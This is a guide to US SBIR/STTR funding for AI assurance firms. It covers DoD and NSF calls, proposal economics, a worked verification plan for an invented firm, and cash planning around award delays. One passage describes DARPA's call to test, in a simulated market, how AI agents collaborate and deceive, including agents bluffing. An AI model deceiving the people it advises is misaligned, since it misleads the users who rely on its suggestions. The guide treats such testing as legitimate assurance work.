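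The Army had a reason to buy a general-purpose tool, since Project Linchpin deals with AI models for many users, whereas an aircraft program needs to test only its own models. Intelligence Community News reports that Striveworks won its Phase II award for AI testing after doing well in this second competition.

Both Army calls accepted SBIR proposals only from winners of a prize competition, a requirement that was easy to miss. The second competition offered up to $603,000 in prizes, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechScalable AI 2 offers cash prizes and contracts toward Project Linchpin*. The Army published the SBIR topic in March 2024 and began taking proposals in October. A firm that first noticed the topic in October was too late to qualify, even though the proposal deadline was four weeks away.

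**The Air Force's 2026 call** concerns assurance as part of a weapon program. HigherGov's *Runtime Assured Autonomy* lists it under air platforms and includes collaborative combat aircraft among its keywords. Runtime assurance means checking an autonomous system while it operates and stepping in if it is about to do something unsafe, for instance by switching to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified. The Air Force expected applicants to meet Level 2 of the CMMC cybersecurity rules. A firm that monitors chatbots would have to learn a lot about flight control to compete.

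### How DARPA's simulated market would work

DARPA asked for the most unusual product of the five, a market-based test for AI agents. It was concerned that soldiers who rely on these agents may accept bad suggestions or absorb hidden biases. Many AI tests check for each behaviour on a list of harmful ones, but DARPA wanted a test that needs no such list. It chose markets because economists have long studied how people bid in them, which gives the tester a human baseline. The test can use only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it should also work on commercial models whose developers keep the internals secret.

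In the simulation, AI agents trade with one another by making bids. Each bid has a time, an asset, a quantity and a price. A made-up news feed changes what the agents know, and the tester watches how they respond. In Phase I, the firm would have to run agents built on at least ten different language models and reach an allocative efficiency above 90%. This standard measure compares the gains from the trades that took place with the largest gains possible:

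efficiency = gains achieved / greatest possible gains

Suppose a seller values an item at $2, one buyer values it at $10, and another values it at $7. Selling to the first buyer creates a gain of $8, the most possible. Selling to the second creates a gain of $5, so the efficiency is 5/8, or 62.5%. The price does not affect efficiency because it only divides the gain between buyer and seller.

High efficiency would show that the simulated market works, but not that its agents are safe. To assess safety, DARPA wanted a Phase II firm to define an error function, which measures how far an agent's decisions differ from those expected of a human. The firm would then test how agents collaborate and deceive, with at least one agent playing the human user. These tests matter most to DARPA's original concern, but they are also the hardest part to validate. An agent that bluffs in an auction may still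 give a soldier honest advice, and a simulated user may not be misled in the same way as a real one.

The final software would go to government testers. DARPA also expected demand from AI companies facing lawsuits over their products' effects on users. The award for going directly to Phase II was $1.8 million, according to *DV026 Pays $1.8M* (2026), a blog post by Granted, which sells grant-writing software. DARPA gave the closing date as 23 October on the call's page and 21 October elsewhere. A firm that finds two dates should work to the earlier one and check DoD's portal.

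### AI calls that are not about assurance

Most AI calls are for new uses of AI. The U.S. Army's *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* describes plans for six AI calls worth about $55 million in fiscal 2025 funds, several linked to Project Linchpin. One Army open topic on AI included data validation and verification among its six subjects, according to Granted, so a firm that checks training data could have applied.

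DoD's *Generative AI BAA Open Topic* (2024) sought applications that would streamline government work, such as virtual assistants and tools for writing documents. An assurance firm would have had to argue that testing such products was itself a useful application, even though DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office might seem a natural customer for assurance.

None of the five assurance calls came from the Navy, but the Navy uses the same portal and a firm should search its topics too. Older calls can also help, since AFWERX notes that past topics may give a firm the name of someone to contact. One older call was the Air Force's 2021 pitch day on the assurance of trusted AI systems, which had awards of up to $1.5 million, according to HigherGov.

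### NSF and other civilian agencies

A firm that doesn't fit any DoD call can apply to NSF, which doesn't ask for particular technologies or buy the results. The applicant needs a technically risky idea with a believable market, but doesn't need a government customer. NSF's topic page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists "Technologies for Trustworthy AI" among its examples, covering systems that are safe, fair, explainable or secure. One recent Phase I award funded a platform that tests how robust AI models are and retrains them, according to the abstract on GrantEngine.

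| | DoD | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Type of award | Contract | Grant for Phase I, cooperative agreement for Phase II |
| Phase I | Up to $200,000 for Air Force specific topics, $250,000 in the Army's 2024 AI call | Up to $305,000 over 6 to 18 months |
| Phase II | Up to $2 million in the same calls | Up to $1.25 million, usually over 24 months |
| Skipping a separate Phase I award | Direct to Phase II, where the topic allows it | Fast-Track, which combines both phases for about $1.56 million |
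| When to apply | New topics every month | Three deadlines a year |
| Possible government buyer | Usually the office behind the topic | None |

Applicants to NSF first send a short Project Pitch and can submit a full Phase I proposal only if NSF invites them. NSF says this spares firms the work of writing a full proposal for an idea that does not fit. A firm can send up to two pitches in 12 months, and no more than three in total for the same technology. An invitation is valid for the next two deadlines. For a firm invited in December 2026, those would be 4 March and 7 July 2027.

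NSF expects to make about 180 SBIR and 50 STTR Phase I awards a year, plus 90 Phase II awards across both programs. Only firms with an NSF Phase I award can apply for Phase II, and if those numbers hold, roughly two in five of them will receive it. The company Granted, which sells to applicants, roughly estimates NSF's past Phase I success rate at 10% to 20%.

NSF suits Larkfield well because Larkfield's university partner can work on public images, and a carmaker or hospital could be the first customer. NSF would also suit Quillon, the fictional red-teaming firm, if Quillon fixed its ownership and proposed a new way to automate attacks. However, NSF will not become a customer once the prototype is finished. In September 2026, NSF put $20 million into a two-year pilot to help small firms bring their technology to market.

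The other civilian programs are much smaller. Homeland Security made 37 awards worth $19.1 million in fiscal 2023, all through specific topics. Its customers include first responders as well as the department itself, so its calls are worth watching for a firm that tests AI for emergency services. Commerce made 62 awards worth $19.2 million, all through open topics. The department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used guidance on managing AI risk. A firm that turns such guidance into automated tests might find interested reviewers there, but the awards are among the smallest.

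### What a proposal is worth

A firm can compare calls by multiplying the award by the chance of winning, then subtracting the cost of writing the proposal:

expected gain = p × A − C

Here p is the chance of winning, A is the award and C is the cost of staff time. Even a short proposal takes work. For its second AI call, the Army asked for five pages on the technology, eight slides on the market, and evidence for every cost, including a screenshot of flight prices. If a founder and an engineer each spend three weeks on a first proposal, their 240 hours cost $24,000 at $100 an hour.

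For a Phase I award under an Air Force specific topic, A is $200,000. At DoD's 24% success rate for specific topics, the average return is $48,000, and the expected gain after staff costs is $24,000. The table applies the same staff cost to two other routes and uses 15%, the middle of Granted's range, as the success rate for NSF.

| Phase I route | Award | Chance | Average return | After staff time |
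|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force open topic, 2025 terms | $75,000 | 16% | $12,000 | −$12,000 |
| Air Force specific topic, 2026 | $200,000 | 24% | $48,000 | +$24,000 |
| NSF | $305,000 | 15% | $45,750 | +$21,750 |

Firms applying to the old open topic lost money if they counted only Phase I, so they must have been applying for the chance at later awards. If a Phase I winner had even an 8% chance of a $1.25 million Phase II award, that would have covered the loss, including the cost of a second proposal.

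The result for specific topics depends heavily on the chance of winning. The firm breaks even at a 12% win rate. At the 10% rate that AFWERX's recent figures suggest, it would lose an average of $4,000 per proposal. A second proposal that reuses half of the first would cost $12,000 and break even at 6%.

The calculation also counts the whole award as a gain, although the firm has to spend most of it on the project. That is reasonable if the firm would otherwise have paid for the work itself. If it would have paid for only half the work, because the other half is adapting the tool to an aircraft that no other customer flies, the award is worth $100,000 to the firm. At a 24% chance of winning, the expected gain is then zero.

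## Writing the proposal: Phase I or straight to Phase II

Some calls let a firm choose between Phase I and Direct to Phase II (D2P2). The choice depends first on what the firm can already show evidence for and who funded that evidence.

### What counts as proof of feasibility

Under AFWERX's *Direct to Phase II (D2P2) FAQs* (2025), a firm's evidence "cannot be based upon or logically extend from" any SBIR or STTR work. For one earlier round, the Department of the Air Force's *Direct to Phase II (D2P2) Proposal Submission Instructions* at first ruled out only evidence that came solely from such work, but an amendment introduced the stricter wording.

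The ban does not cover work funded from other sources. An assurance firm could rely on a test that a carmaker paid for, or on a study it funded with investors' money. AFWERX decides case by case, during evaluation and negotiation, so a firm cannot get a ruling before it writes the proposal. It should keep dated records of who paid for each result.

A firm that accepts a Phase I award gives up the D2P2 route for the same work. AFWERX gives each successful Phase I firm one chance to apply for a follow-on Phase II award. If that application fails, the firm can't reuse the Phase I results in a D2P2 proposal. It would need new evidence that someone else paid for, or a government customer willing to fund Phase III.

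| Air Force route | Evidence needed before applying | Military contacts needed before applying |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, specific topic | A credible plan | None, because the topic comes with a customer |
| Phase I, open topic | A credible plan and an exact account of a user's problem | None, though talking to users helps |
| D2P2, specific topic | A finished feasibility study | Usually none |
| D2P2, open topic | A finished feasibility study | At least two people, who sign a memorandum |

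The last route is the hardest for a firm with no military contacts. A founder who spent a quarter of their time for four months looking for people to sign would spend about 170 hours on it, or $17,000 at $100 an hour. The firm would also have paid for the feasibility study.

### The customer memorandum

The Customer Memorandum that open-topic applicants need for Phase II has spaces for three signatures from the Air Force or another part of the military, according to AFWERX's *Customer Memorandum Frequently Asked Questions* (2025):

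- The end user belongs to the unit that would use the product.
- The customer belongs to the organisation that would buy it for that unit.
- The technical point of contact (TPOC) oversees the contract for the government.

The TPOC must be a military or civilian member of the Department of the Air Force, and can also be the customer or the end user. The customer and end user must be different people, so a firm needs at least two signatories. AFWERX sets no minimum rank but wants people with influence over needs, requirements or funding, so a keen analyst without that influence is a weak choice.

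AFWERX won't evaluate an open-topic D2P2 proposal without the memorandum, though it does not bind anyone to buy the product or contribute money. The firm can submit only one memorandum. Other interested units can write letters of support, which reviewers read but do not score. AFWERX revises the form for each call, so a firm that applies again has to collect the signatures again.

The calls that replaced the old open topics may have different requirements. AFWERX still lists a signed memorandum as a condition of Direct to Phase II (D2P2), although its 2025 guidance says topics outside the open program generally do not need one. Firms should follow the instructions for their topic.

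DARPA's *Phase II Proposal Instructions* (2026) set the opposite rule and, on ethics grounds, do not allow letters of endorsement from government personnel. A firm with an Air Force officer's endorsement therefore cannot attach it to a DARPA proposal.

### Finding an end user and a technical point of contact

The topic author is the easiest person to reach, but only during pre-release. Once the call opens, all questions and answers are public, according to the Department of the Navy's *Delivering Innovation to the Warfighter* (2026).

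If no topic fits, the firm can start with a small business office. The one at Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains most Air Force equipment, offers to be a "front door" to the people responsible for requirements (AFMC, 2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory's office runs matchmaking events (AFRL, *Small Business Office*). AFWERX's *Post-Reauthorization Update & Path Forward* (2026) lists conferences where firms could meet AFWERX staff that year, including the department's IT and cyber conference in August.

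Looking for the end user first makes sense because they should know which office buys their equipment. The customer and end user then appoint the TPOC. For a firm that tests image classifiers, the end user might be a unit that operates counter-drone equipment, the customer its program office, and the TPOC a laboratory engineer who understands neural networks. That engineer would probably respond better to a one-page summary of test results on a public drone classifier than to a sales presentation.

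Arrowhead Center's *FY24 USAF Quick Start Guide* told Phase I applicants to an open topic that they did not need to have spoken to the customer, but had to explain exactly what the customer needed and why. For example, "Counter-drone crews do not know how small a change in the image makes the classifier call a drone a bird" describes a problem that a reviewer can check, while "The Air Force needs trustworthy AI" would be too vague.

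### What reviewers judge

DoD's standard criteria for judging proposals, from most to least important, are the technical merit of the approach, the qualifications of the team, and the potential for commercial or government use. The Air Force adds defence need as a criterion. According to the National Academies, past performance is not a major factor, which helps new firms.

The services weight the evaluation criteria differently. The Army has given technical approach 35%, commercial potential 25%, programmatic potential 20%, benefit to the Army 15% and proposal quality 2% (these add up to 97%). A team of verification researchers could easily neglect everything except technical approach. As a rough example, if they earned 90% of the marks for technical approach and 40% for the next three criteria, they would have 55.5 points, while a firm that earned 70% on all four would have 66.5.

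The National Academies found that the Air Force's call for open-topic proposals ranked defence need first, technical approach second and commercial potential third, but program managers said the three were weighted equally. A firm can satisfy both accounts by explaining the military problem as carefully as the technical approach.

Knowing who will read the proposal also helps. The Air Force uses at least three reviewers and adds up their scores. For an open topic, it picks the best-matched reviewers from a pool, so a proposal on formal verification may go to someone who has never used it. The Navy includes the topic's author on the panel. At DARPA, the program manager evaluates proposals with input from colleagues, so one person's view of the problem matters a lot.

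### What goes into the proposal

A DoD proposal has seven volumes. For DARPA's Phase II, they are a cover sheet, a technical volume, a cost volume, a report on sales from earlier awards, supporting documents, a training module on fraud and waste, and the foreign-ties disclosure. A firm with no earlier awards can skip the sales report.

DARPA normally limits the technical volume to 20 pages and ignores marketing material. The core of the volume is the statement of work, which describes each task, where and how the firm will do it, the schedule, and what the government will receive. If the firm wants an "other transaction", a more flexible agreement than a standard contract, it also needs a payment plan that lists each milestone's due date, price, and exit criteria, which determine when the milestone is complete.

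An assurance firm should word the exit criteria so that payment doesn't depend on a favorable result. A milestone such as "deliver robustness results for 1,000 images" lets the firm report a fragile classifier and still be paid, whereas "show that the classifier is robust" does not.

The budget covers more than salaries and equipment. Overhead pays for the costs of running the technical work, such as benefits and office space. General and administrative costs, or G&A, pay for running the company, including accounting and legal advice. The fee is profit. If L is direct labour, D is other direct costs, and o, g and f are the rates for overhead, G&A and fee, one common way to calculate the price is:

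price = (L × (1 + o) + D) × (1 + g) × (1 + f)

DARPA wants evidence for every cost, such as pay stubs for staff and quotes for equipment. To get a contract that reimburses its costs, a firm also needs an accounting system that government auditors accept. A small startup may not have one, in which case DARPA can use a fixed-price contract.

For Phase II, DARPA allows up to five more pages on how the technology will reach users. An assurance firm should name a buyer there and explain what decision its test would help that buyer make. The firm may also submit letters from private customers.

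A firm can send the same proposal to several agencies, but it must disclose the overlap and cannot legally accept two awards for essentially the same work.

### Mistakes that rule a proposal out

AFWERX told a first-time applicant that exceeding the maximum duration was the number one ground for disqualification. The mistake is easy to make because the limits differ. The Navy's Phase I lasts 12 months, the Air Force's lasts at most six, and one Space Force STTR call in 2026 allowed only three. A Navy Phase I plan would therefore be disqualified at the Air Force unless the firm shortened it. A Navy Phase II plan can run for 30 months, six more than the Air Force allows.

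Deadlines are just as strict. Calls usually close at noon Eastern time, and the Department of the Air Force's *SBIR X23.5 Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2023) made no exception for a slow website. The Department of Defense's *DOD SBIR 24.2 BAA Preface* also ruled out evaluating any proposal without a completed and signed foreign-disclosure form. Exceeding the budget ceiling is another avoidable risk.

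### A worked Phase I plan

Pellworth is an invented firm with four employees and no military contacts. It has a method for proving that a vision model's label cannot change when the image changes within set limits. It has used the method only on small networks and cannot yet show that it is feasible for a realistic one, so it applies for Phase I. It applies under an imagined Air Force specific topic on counter-drone classifiers, which allows up to six months and $200,000. The technical figures and rates below are illustrative.

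The method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose that the score for "drone" minus the score for "bird" is 2a − 3b + 1, where a and b are values inside the network. On the original image, a is 1 and b is 0.4, so the difference is 1.8 and the label is "drone". If the permitted changes can move each value by at most 0.1, the smallest possible difference is:

2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.3

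The smallest calculated difference is above zero, so no permitted change can flip the label. In a large network, the calculated ranges grow wider than the real ones at each layer. The smallest calculated difference may then fall below zero even though no permitted change flips the label, and the result is inconclusive. Pellworth's technical risk is that this will happen too often.

**The model and the question.** Pellworth will train ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image classifier, to tell drones from birds in public images. It will test the model on 1,000 images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2 brightness steps. It will fix the images and the limit before the first test, so it cannot later choose whichever give the best result.

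**The success test.** N is the number of images that the model labels correctly before any change. A is the number whose label a search program manages to flip, and P is the number that Pellworth proves safe. The result is the share of unflipped images that it proves safe:

R = P / (N − A)

Phase I succeeds if R is at least 75%, with no more than ten minutes of computing per image. If N is 950, A is 180 and P is 620, then R is 620/770, or 81%, and the method passes. The classifier's accuracy under attack is lower, between 62% and 77%. A fragile model does not make the project fail, because the test is whether Pellworth can measure a model's robustness.

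If R is below 40% on a pilot set of 200 images in month 4, Pellworth will stop trying to make the method work on ResNet-18 and report the largest network the method can handle. A final R between 40% and 75% would show progress but not prove feasibility. If the search flips even one image that Pellworth has "proved" safe, the proof software has an error, and Pellworth must withdraw all its results until it finds the cause.

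| Month | Work | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train the model and fix the test | The model, the list of images and the written test rules |
| 2 | Run the method on a smaller network | Results for 200 images and a list of technical obstacles |
| 3 | Adapt the method to ResNet-18 | Preliminary report |
| 4 | Run the pilot, with an outside consultant trying to break the proofs | Pilot results and a decision to continue or stop |
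| 5 | Run all 1,000 images | Full results, including every undecided image |
| 6 | Analyse the results with the topic's end user | Final report and Phase II plan |

AFWERX requires only the preliminary and final reports for a specific-topic Phase I. The other four deliverables can be short, but they give the TPOC a chance to object while Pellworth can still change course. The final report is due within the six months.

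| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher | 520 hours at $80 | $41,600 |
| Engineer | 520 hours at $70 | $36,400 |
| Founder, for meetings with users | 100 hours at $60 | $6,000 |
| Overhead | 60% of labour | $50,400 |
| Computing, travel and consultant | $4,000 + $4,000 + $6,000 | $14,000 |
| G&A | 15% of the costs above | $22,260 |
| Fee | 7% of all costs | $11,946 |
| **Price** | | **$182,606** |

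The computing budget is small because one full run takes at most 167 hours. At $3 an hour, that costs about $500, so $4,000 pays for eight runs. If Pellworth had listed only labour and direct purchases, it would have asked for $98,000 and had to pay almost $73,000 of overhead and G&A from other funds.

### The Phase II version

In Phase II, Pellworth would move from a public model to one that the Air Force uses.

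| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-18, trained by Pellworth | The counter-drone program's classifier, or a substitute that the TPOC accepts |
| Changes to the image | Up to 2 brightness steps per pixel | Also blur, haze and lighting, within ranges that the end user sets |
| Success test | R of at least 75% | The same on the program's classifier, with two government testers repeating the results unaided |
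| Failure condition | R below 40% in month 4 | No usable model by month 6, or R below 40% in month 12 |
| Main deliverable | A report with all the results | A prototype tool and reports on three versions of the classifier |
| Length | 6 months | 24 months |
| Price | $182,606 | $1,821,140 |

The Phase II price assumes $800,000 of labour, enough for about two and a half people full time, and $200,000 of other direct costs. It fits the Air Force's $2 million limit for specific topics but exceeds DARPA's $1.8 million limit by $21,140. DARPA also typically splits its $1.8 million into a $1 million base and an $800,000 option, which the program manager may decide not to use. For DARPA, Pellworth should therefore plan to have a working tool by the end of the base period.

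Pellworth could submit the same Phase II plan as a D2P2 proposal if it already had the ResNet-18 results. At the rates above, the study would have cost it $170,660, excluding the fee. Spending that much just to skip Phase I would be a gamble. If a commercial customer had already paid for the study, D2P2 would be the better choice.

### Getting access to the model

Pellworth needs the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to prove anything about it. With only the outputs, Pellworth can search for changes that flip the label but cannot prove that none exist. The contractor that built the classifier may own the weights and refuse to share them, so Pellworth should ask about this during pre-release. If the contractor does refuse, Pellworth could run the tool on the contractor's computers and take away only the results.

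Phase I should not depend on government data. According to HigherGov, Phase I firms in the Air Force's 2026 call on runtime assurance could use their own models and simulations, and government models or equipment might follow in Phase II. Even public images can cause delay if they show people. DARPA requires an ethics review for research that uses data about humans, including public data, and DARPA's own approval can take a few weeks to a few months. Pellworth can probably avoid this delay by choosing images that contain only drones, birds and sky.

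Connecting a tool to a military network requires an authority to operate, which is a security approval that needs a government sponsor. AFWERX cannot pay directly for the services that help a firm get this approval, so Pellworth should find out early who would pay for them.

DoD does not accept classified SBIR or STTR proposals, and a firm whose project involves classified information must have or obtain a security clearance. Without one, Pellworth could develop the tool on public models and train cleared government staff to run it. But it might never see the results, and would have to fix errors using only what the staff could tell it. The plan should include time for this debugging and a public test case that reproduces common errors.

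An assurance firm may also have a conflict of interest. DARPA does not let a company work as a technical performer while providing it with advisory or similar support services, and it asks about any such work in the past year. A firm that advises a DARPA office on how to evaluate AI could lose the chance to develop a tool there. The firm should also disclose any income from the developer of the model it will test.

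### Reporting that a test found no defect

Pellworth's best possible result is that it found nothing wrong, which is hard to distinguish from not having looked properly. Suppose that a tester draws 300 images at random and the classifier gets all of them right. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At an error rate of 1%, the chance is still about 5%. The test therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a claim that the error rate is below about 1% on images like those in the sample. It doesn't support that claim against an attacker, who chooses the worst image instead of a random one. A proof covers the attacker's permitted changes, but only for the images Pellworth tested.

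The report should therefore state what Pellworth tested, which changes it allowed, how long it searched, and how many images it could not decide. It can also show that the method finds defects when they exist. For example, the consultant could plant faults in 20 copies of the model without telling Pellworth which copies. If Pellworth found 18 of them, a clean result on another model would be more credible. The consultant should also include copies without faults to check for false alarms. In the runtime assurance call, the Air Force did not want a monitor that shut down autonomy that was working correctly.

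### Promising a product or promising evidence

Pellworth does not yet know whether its method works on a realistic network, so in Phase I it can promise evidence on that question but can't honestly promise a finished product. Founders are tempted to promise one because reviewers score commercial potential. Promising evidence suits the program, since AFWERX's *PY26 SBIR STTR Definitions and Suitability Resources* describes SBIR and STTR awards as money for research, development, test and evaluation.

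ResilienX won an Air Force Phase I contract in June 2026 for software that monitors AI models on drones and warns operators when performance drops. According to OrangeSlices' *ResilienX Wins AFWERX SBIR Phase I for Explainable AI Model-Health Monitoring* (2026), the company will demonstrate its existing platform and validate the approach with Air Force stakeholders. The public announcement gives no numerical target. A proposal for such a monitor should include one, such as how many failures the monitor must catch, how early, and with how many false alarms.

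Pellworth can also base its commercial case on the evidence. It could plan to sell assessments at $60,000 each to companies that make drone detectors for airports, and to sell the tool itself once Phase II is complete. The first customers would pay for a report that helps them decide whether to release a new version of their classifier.

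## How long the money takes, and how to plan cash around it

Pellworth, the invented firm planning a six-month Phase I, must wait for a signed contract before it can start work, even after the Air Force picks its proposal. If every office meets its deadline, the firm will still have to pay its staff from other money for about six months after the call closes.

### From the closing date to the first payment

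The SBA requires most agencies to tell applicants the result within 90 days of the closing date, and recommends that they issue the award within 180 days. An agency can ask the SBA for up to 90 more days to send its notices. NSF and the National Institutes of Health have a year for the notice and 15 months for the award. If a firm applies to NSF by the 4 March 2027 deadline, its award could arrive in early June 2028 and still be on time.

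DoD publishes target dates for each call. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the military's supplies, lists them in *Small Business Innovation Programs*. For the last release of 2026, which closed on 21 October, evaluations are due by 19 January 2027 and awards by 19 April. Those dates fall exactly 90 and 180 days after the close, so they are the SBA's limits, not estimates of when a particular office will sign.

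AFWERX emails the firms it selects and tells them not to start work yet. A government negotiator or contracting officer then gets in touch to agree the contract. AFWERX also checks the risks of each proposal it is considering before it makes an award. The firm can start once both sides have signed, but it is paid only after it has met a milestone and sent an invoice.

### How often agencies meet the deadlines

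In fiscal 2023, DoD usually notified winners on time, but it took much longer to sign contracts for specific topics than for open ones, according to GAO.

| Agency and kind of topic | Winners notified on time | Awards issued on time |
|---|---|---|
| DoD, open | 96% | 94% |
| DoD, specific | 85% | 61% |
| Air Force, open | – | 98% |
| Air Force, specific | – | 36% |
| Energy, specific | 66% | 96% |
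| NASA, specific | 100% | 98% |
| Homeland Security, specific | 100% | 86% |
| Commerce, open | 51% | 100% |
| NSF, open | 71% | 91% |

DoD officials attributed the Air Force's gap to its contracting practice. AFWERX issued the open-topic awards itself and set aside periods when its contracting staff worked only on them. Specific-topic awards were issued by the organisation that sponsored the topic.

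If that explanation is right, a firm should ask who will sign its contract. The Department of Energy had no significant difference between its open and specific topics, which also suggests that a topic's breadth does not cause the delay. The Air Force is now replacing its broad open topics, so more of its applicants may face the slower process unless AFWERX's own staff also handle the new focused topics. The Air Force's 36% pulled down DoD's average, so the rest of DoD must have issued more than 61% of its specific-topic awards on time.

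The 36% covers only awards that the Air Force eventually made, so it leaves out any firm that was selected but never got a contract. It also does not show how late the other 64% were. In its 2026 article announcing new calls, AFWERX wrote that it issues most awards within three to nine months, but it did not say when that period starts. If it starts at a closing date of 5 January 2027, nine months would end on 5 October 2027.

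DoD used to be slower overall. According to GAO, it issued 65% of its awards on time from fiscal 2016 to 2021, compared with 85% for civilian agencies other than NSF and the National Institutes of Health. In fiscal 2023, DoD's rate was about 75% for open and specific topics combined.

The SBA has since added the relevant dates to the award data on SBIR.gov. A firm can download the file and count the days between closing and award at the branch it is applying to, which is a better guide than a department-wide average.

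Contracting is one cause of delay. Agency officials told GAO that timing also depends on the number of proposals and the number of reviewers who know the technology. SBA officials blamed some late notices on the new checks for foreign ties. At the Department of Energy, the share of specific-topic winners notified on time fell from 99% in fiscal 2022 to 66% a year later. Congress widened the foreign-ties checks in 2026, so they could take longer still.

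### What firms say about the wait

GAO interviewed 22 randomly chosen firms that had won awards. Several thought SBIR and STTR took about as long as other funding, while others found the application process longer. Two said the agency issued their award late without moving the project's start date, which left them less time for the work, and one of them said the quality had probably suffered. An official at one agency thought this was uncommon, and another agency said it extends awards when it causes a delay. GAO interviewed too few firms to estimate how often late awards shorten projects.

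If the Air Force signed two months late and kept the original end date, Pellworth would have four months instead of six to adapt its method, run the pilot and test all 1,000 images. It would probably have to drop the outside consultant's attempt to break the proofs, the check that makes the results believable. Before signing, Pellworth should ask the contracting officer to count the six months from the date of signature.

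AI companies in general also want contracts quickly. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of varying size, age, location and experience with DoD, then interviewed some of them about their answers. Bowne found that they saw DoD as an attractive customer despite its contracting process. They preferred contracts that DoD awarded promptly and that they could negotiate and revise as the work went on.

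The survey measured opinions, not waiting times. It covered defence contracts in general, so it does not show how assurance firms feel about SBIR. Companies with no interest in defence may have been less likely to answer. Bowne completed the thesis in February 2023, well before the lapse gave firms a new reason to doubt that the money would arrive.

### What the lapse did to firms

When the lapse began in October 2025, DoD froze the topics already in pre-release, according to a notice from NAWCTSD, the Navy's training systems centre in Orlando. The centre warned that incremental funding, which an agency adds to a contract in stages, and changes to existing contracts could be late. A firm with a valid contract could therefore still run short of cash.

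The freeze stretched the wait for applicants to one DoD call to 14 months, from the release of topics to the target date for a contract. According to DLA, DoD released the topics on 3 September 2025, opened them for proposals on 13 April 2026 and closed them on 13 May, with awards due by 9 November. For DoD's June 2026 topics, the same wait is seven and a half months.

Some firms had been selected but had no signed contract. Early in the lapse, DoD told companies that it would go ahead with pending awards only if money from fiscal 2025 was still available, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), which cited Breaking Defense. In April 2026, after the lapse had ended, AFWERX said that the fate of projects selected in 2025 but not yet under contract would depend heavily on its budget and on whether the topic's owner still needed the technology. Congress had prorated the SBIR budget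 for fiscal 2026 in the defence appropriations act, and AFWERX expected this to have a significant effect but gave no figure.

DoD announced new funding opportunities in *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization* (Department of War, 2026) on the day the lapse ended. Contracts took longer to resume. AFWERX expected to make Phase I awards in about August for one Space Force STTR call. The Air Force Research Laboratory was awarding research contracts again by the end of June, according to *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts* (Host, 2026).

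The lapse's effect on workers and businesses is harder to establish. Before the lapse, Senator Markey predicted "expansive layoffs" in *Impact of SBIR and STTR Authorization Lapse*, and his office warned that more than 10,000 small businesses would lose their DoD contracts. The warning about contracts was too pessimistic, because existing awards stayed valid. In January 2026, five industry groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wrote to congressional leaders that the lapse had frozen meaningful funding, MeriTalk reported.

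Erin Neal, a lobbyist for firms with DoD and NASA awards, told Zhang in March that her clients were "running on fumes". They could not easily switch to other defence funding, because it often requires more mature technology. Kate Hudson of the Association of American Universities said the lapse had strained partnerships between universities and small firms and made it harder to keep early-career researchers. None of these accounts includes a count of layoffs or closures.

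### A cash plan from January 2027

Suppose Pellworth spends $90,000 a month, has no other income and answers the Air Force call that closes on 5 January 2027. The call is for specific topics, and the Air Force was on time in only 36% of cases for calls of that kind. The result is due by 5 April and the contract by 4 July.

The plan below assumes that the Air Force meets both dates. It uses the $323,000 ceiling for Phase I, although the topic may set a lower limit, and assumes that Pellworth's existing staff do all the work. It also assumes that Pellworth submits its Phase II proposal on the day Phase I ends, waits another 180 days and wins. At any date:

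shortfall = monthly spending × months since 5 January 2027 − award income

| Period | Stage | Spending | Award income | Shortfall at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January to 4 July 2027 | Waiting for Phase I | $540,000 | $0 | $540,000 |
| 4 July 2027 to 4 January 2028 | Phase I | $540,000 | $323,000 | $757,000 |
| 4 January to 2 July 2028 | Waiting for Phase II | $540,000 | $0 | $1,297,000 |

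During Phase I, the award brings in about $54,000 a month, so Pellworth still needs $36,000 a month from elsewhere. Over the 18 months, the award covers only a fifth of its spending. A $2.1 million Phase II would then provide $87,500 a month, which would nearly cover the firm's costs but would not replace the $1.3 million it has already used.

The bank balance will be lower than the table shows, because the table spreads the award evenly over the six months. Suppose the Air Force pays half the award after the preliminary report in month three and half after the final report, each time 30 days after the invoice. The first payment would arrive in early November 2027, by which time Pellworth would have spent $900,000. If it had started with $800,000, it would have run out of money about a month before that. If the first Phase II payment also took four months to arrive, the shortfall would reach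 almost $1.66 million.

Delays and choices about spending change the result considerably:

| Plan | Phase II starts | Shortfall at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on time, $323,000 for Phase I | July 2028 | $1,297,000 |
| The same, but with the $182,606 Phase I that Pellworth budgeted | July 2028 | $1,437,000 |
| Phase I contract three months late | October 2028 | $1,567,000 |
| Both contracts three months late | January 2029 | $1,837,000 |
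| Everything on time, spending held to $54,000 a month | July 2028 | $649,000 |

A cautious founder would plan for the fourth row. In all five rows, a 24-month Phase II would finish before the programs' authority next expires, in September 2031.

Pellworth could fill the gap with commercial work. Earning $1.3 million would take 22 of its planned $60,000 assessments, and the staff who do them would have less time for Phase I. If it sells shares instead, it has to check that it will still pass the ownership test on the day of the award.

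Pellworth also needs a plan for losing, which is the more likely outcome given DoD's 24% success rate for specific topics. It will have spent $270,000 by 5 April 2027, and it should decide before then what to cut if the Air Force turns it down. It should leave the award out of its budget until the contract is signed.

Applying for several awards spreads the risk. Neal told Zhang that her clients usually submit seven or eight proposals to win one or two. If the first proposal cost $24,000 in staff time and each of the next seven cost half that because it reused earlier work, all eight would cost $108,000, more than Pellworth spends in a month.

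Agencies may issue more calls in 2027. Florida High Tech Corridor (2026), an economic development group, expects an unusually active year because SBIR money was carried over from fiscal 2026. The same contracting offices may then have more awards to sign.

### How Direct to Phase II changes the plan

If Pellworth had already finished a feasibility study and the topic accepted D2P2 proposals, it could apply for Phase II in the same January call and start in July 2027, a year earlier than under the Phase I plan. Its shortfall at that point would be $540,000. A $2.1 million award would then leave it only $2,500 short each month, not counting late payments.

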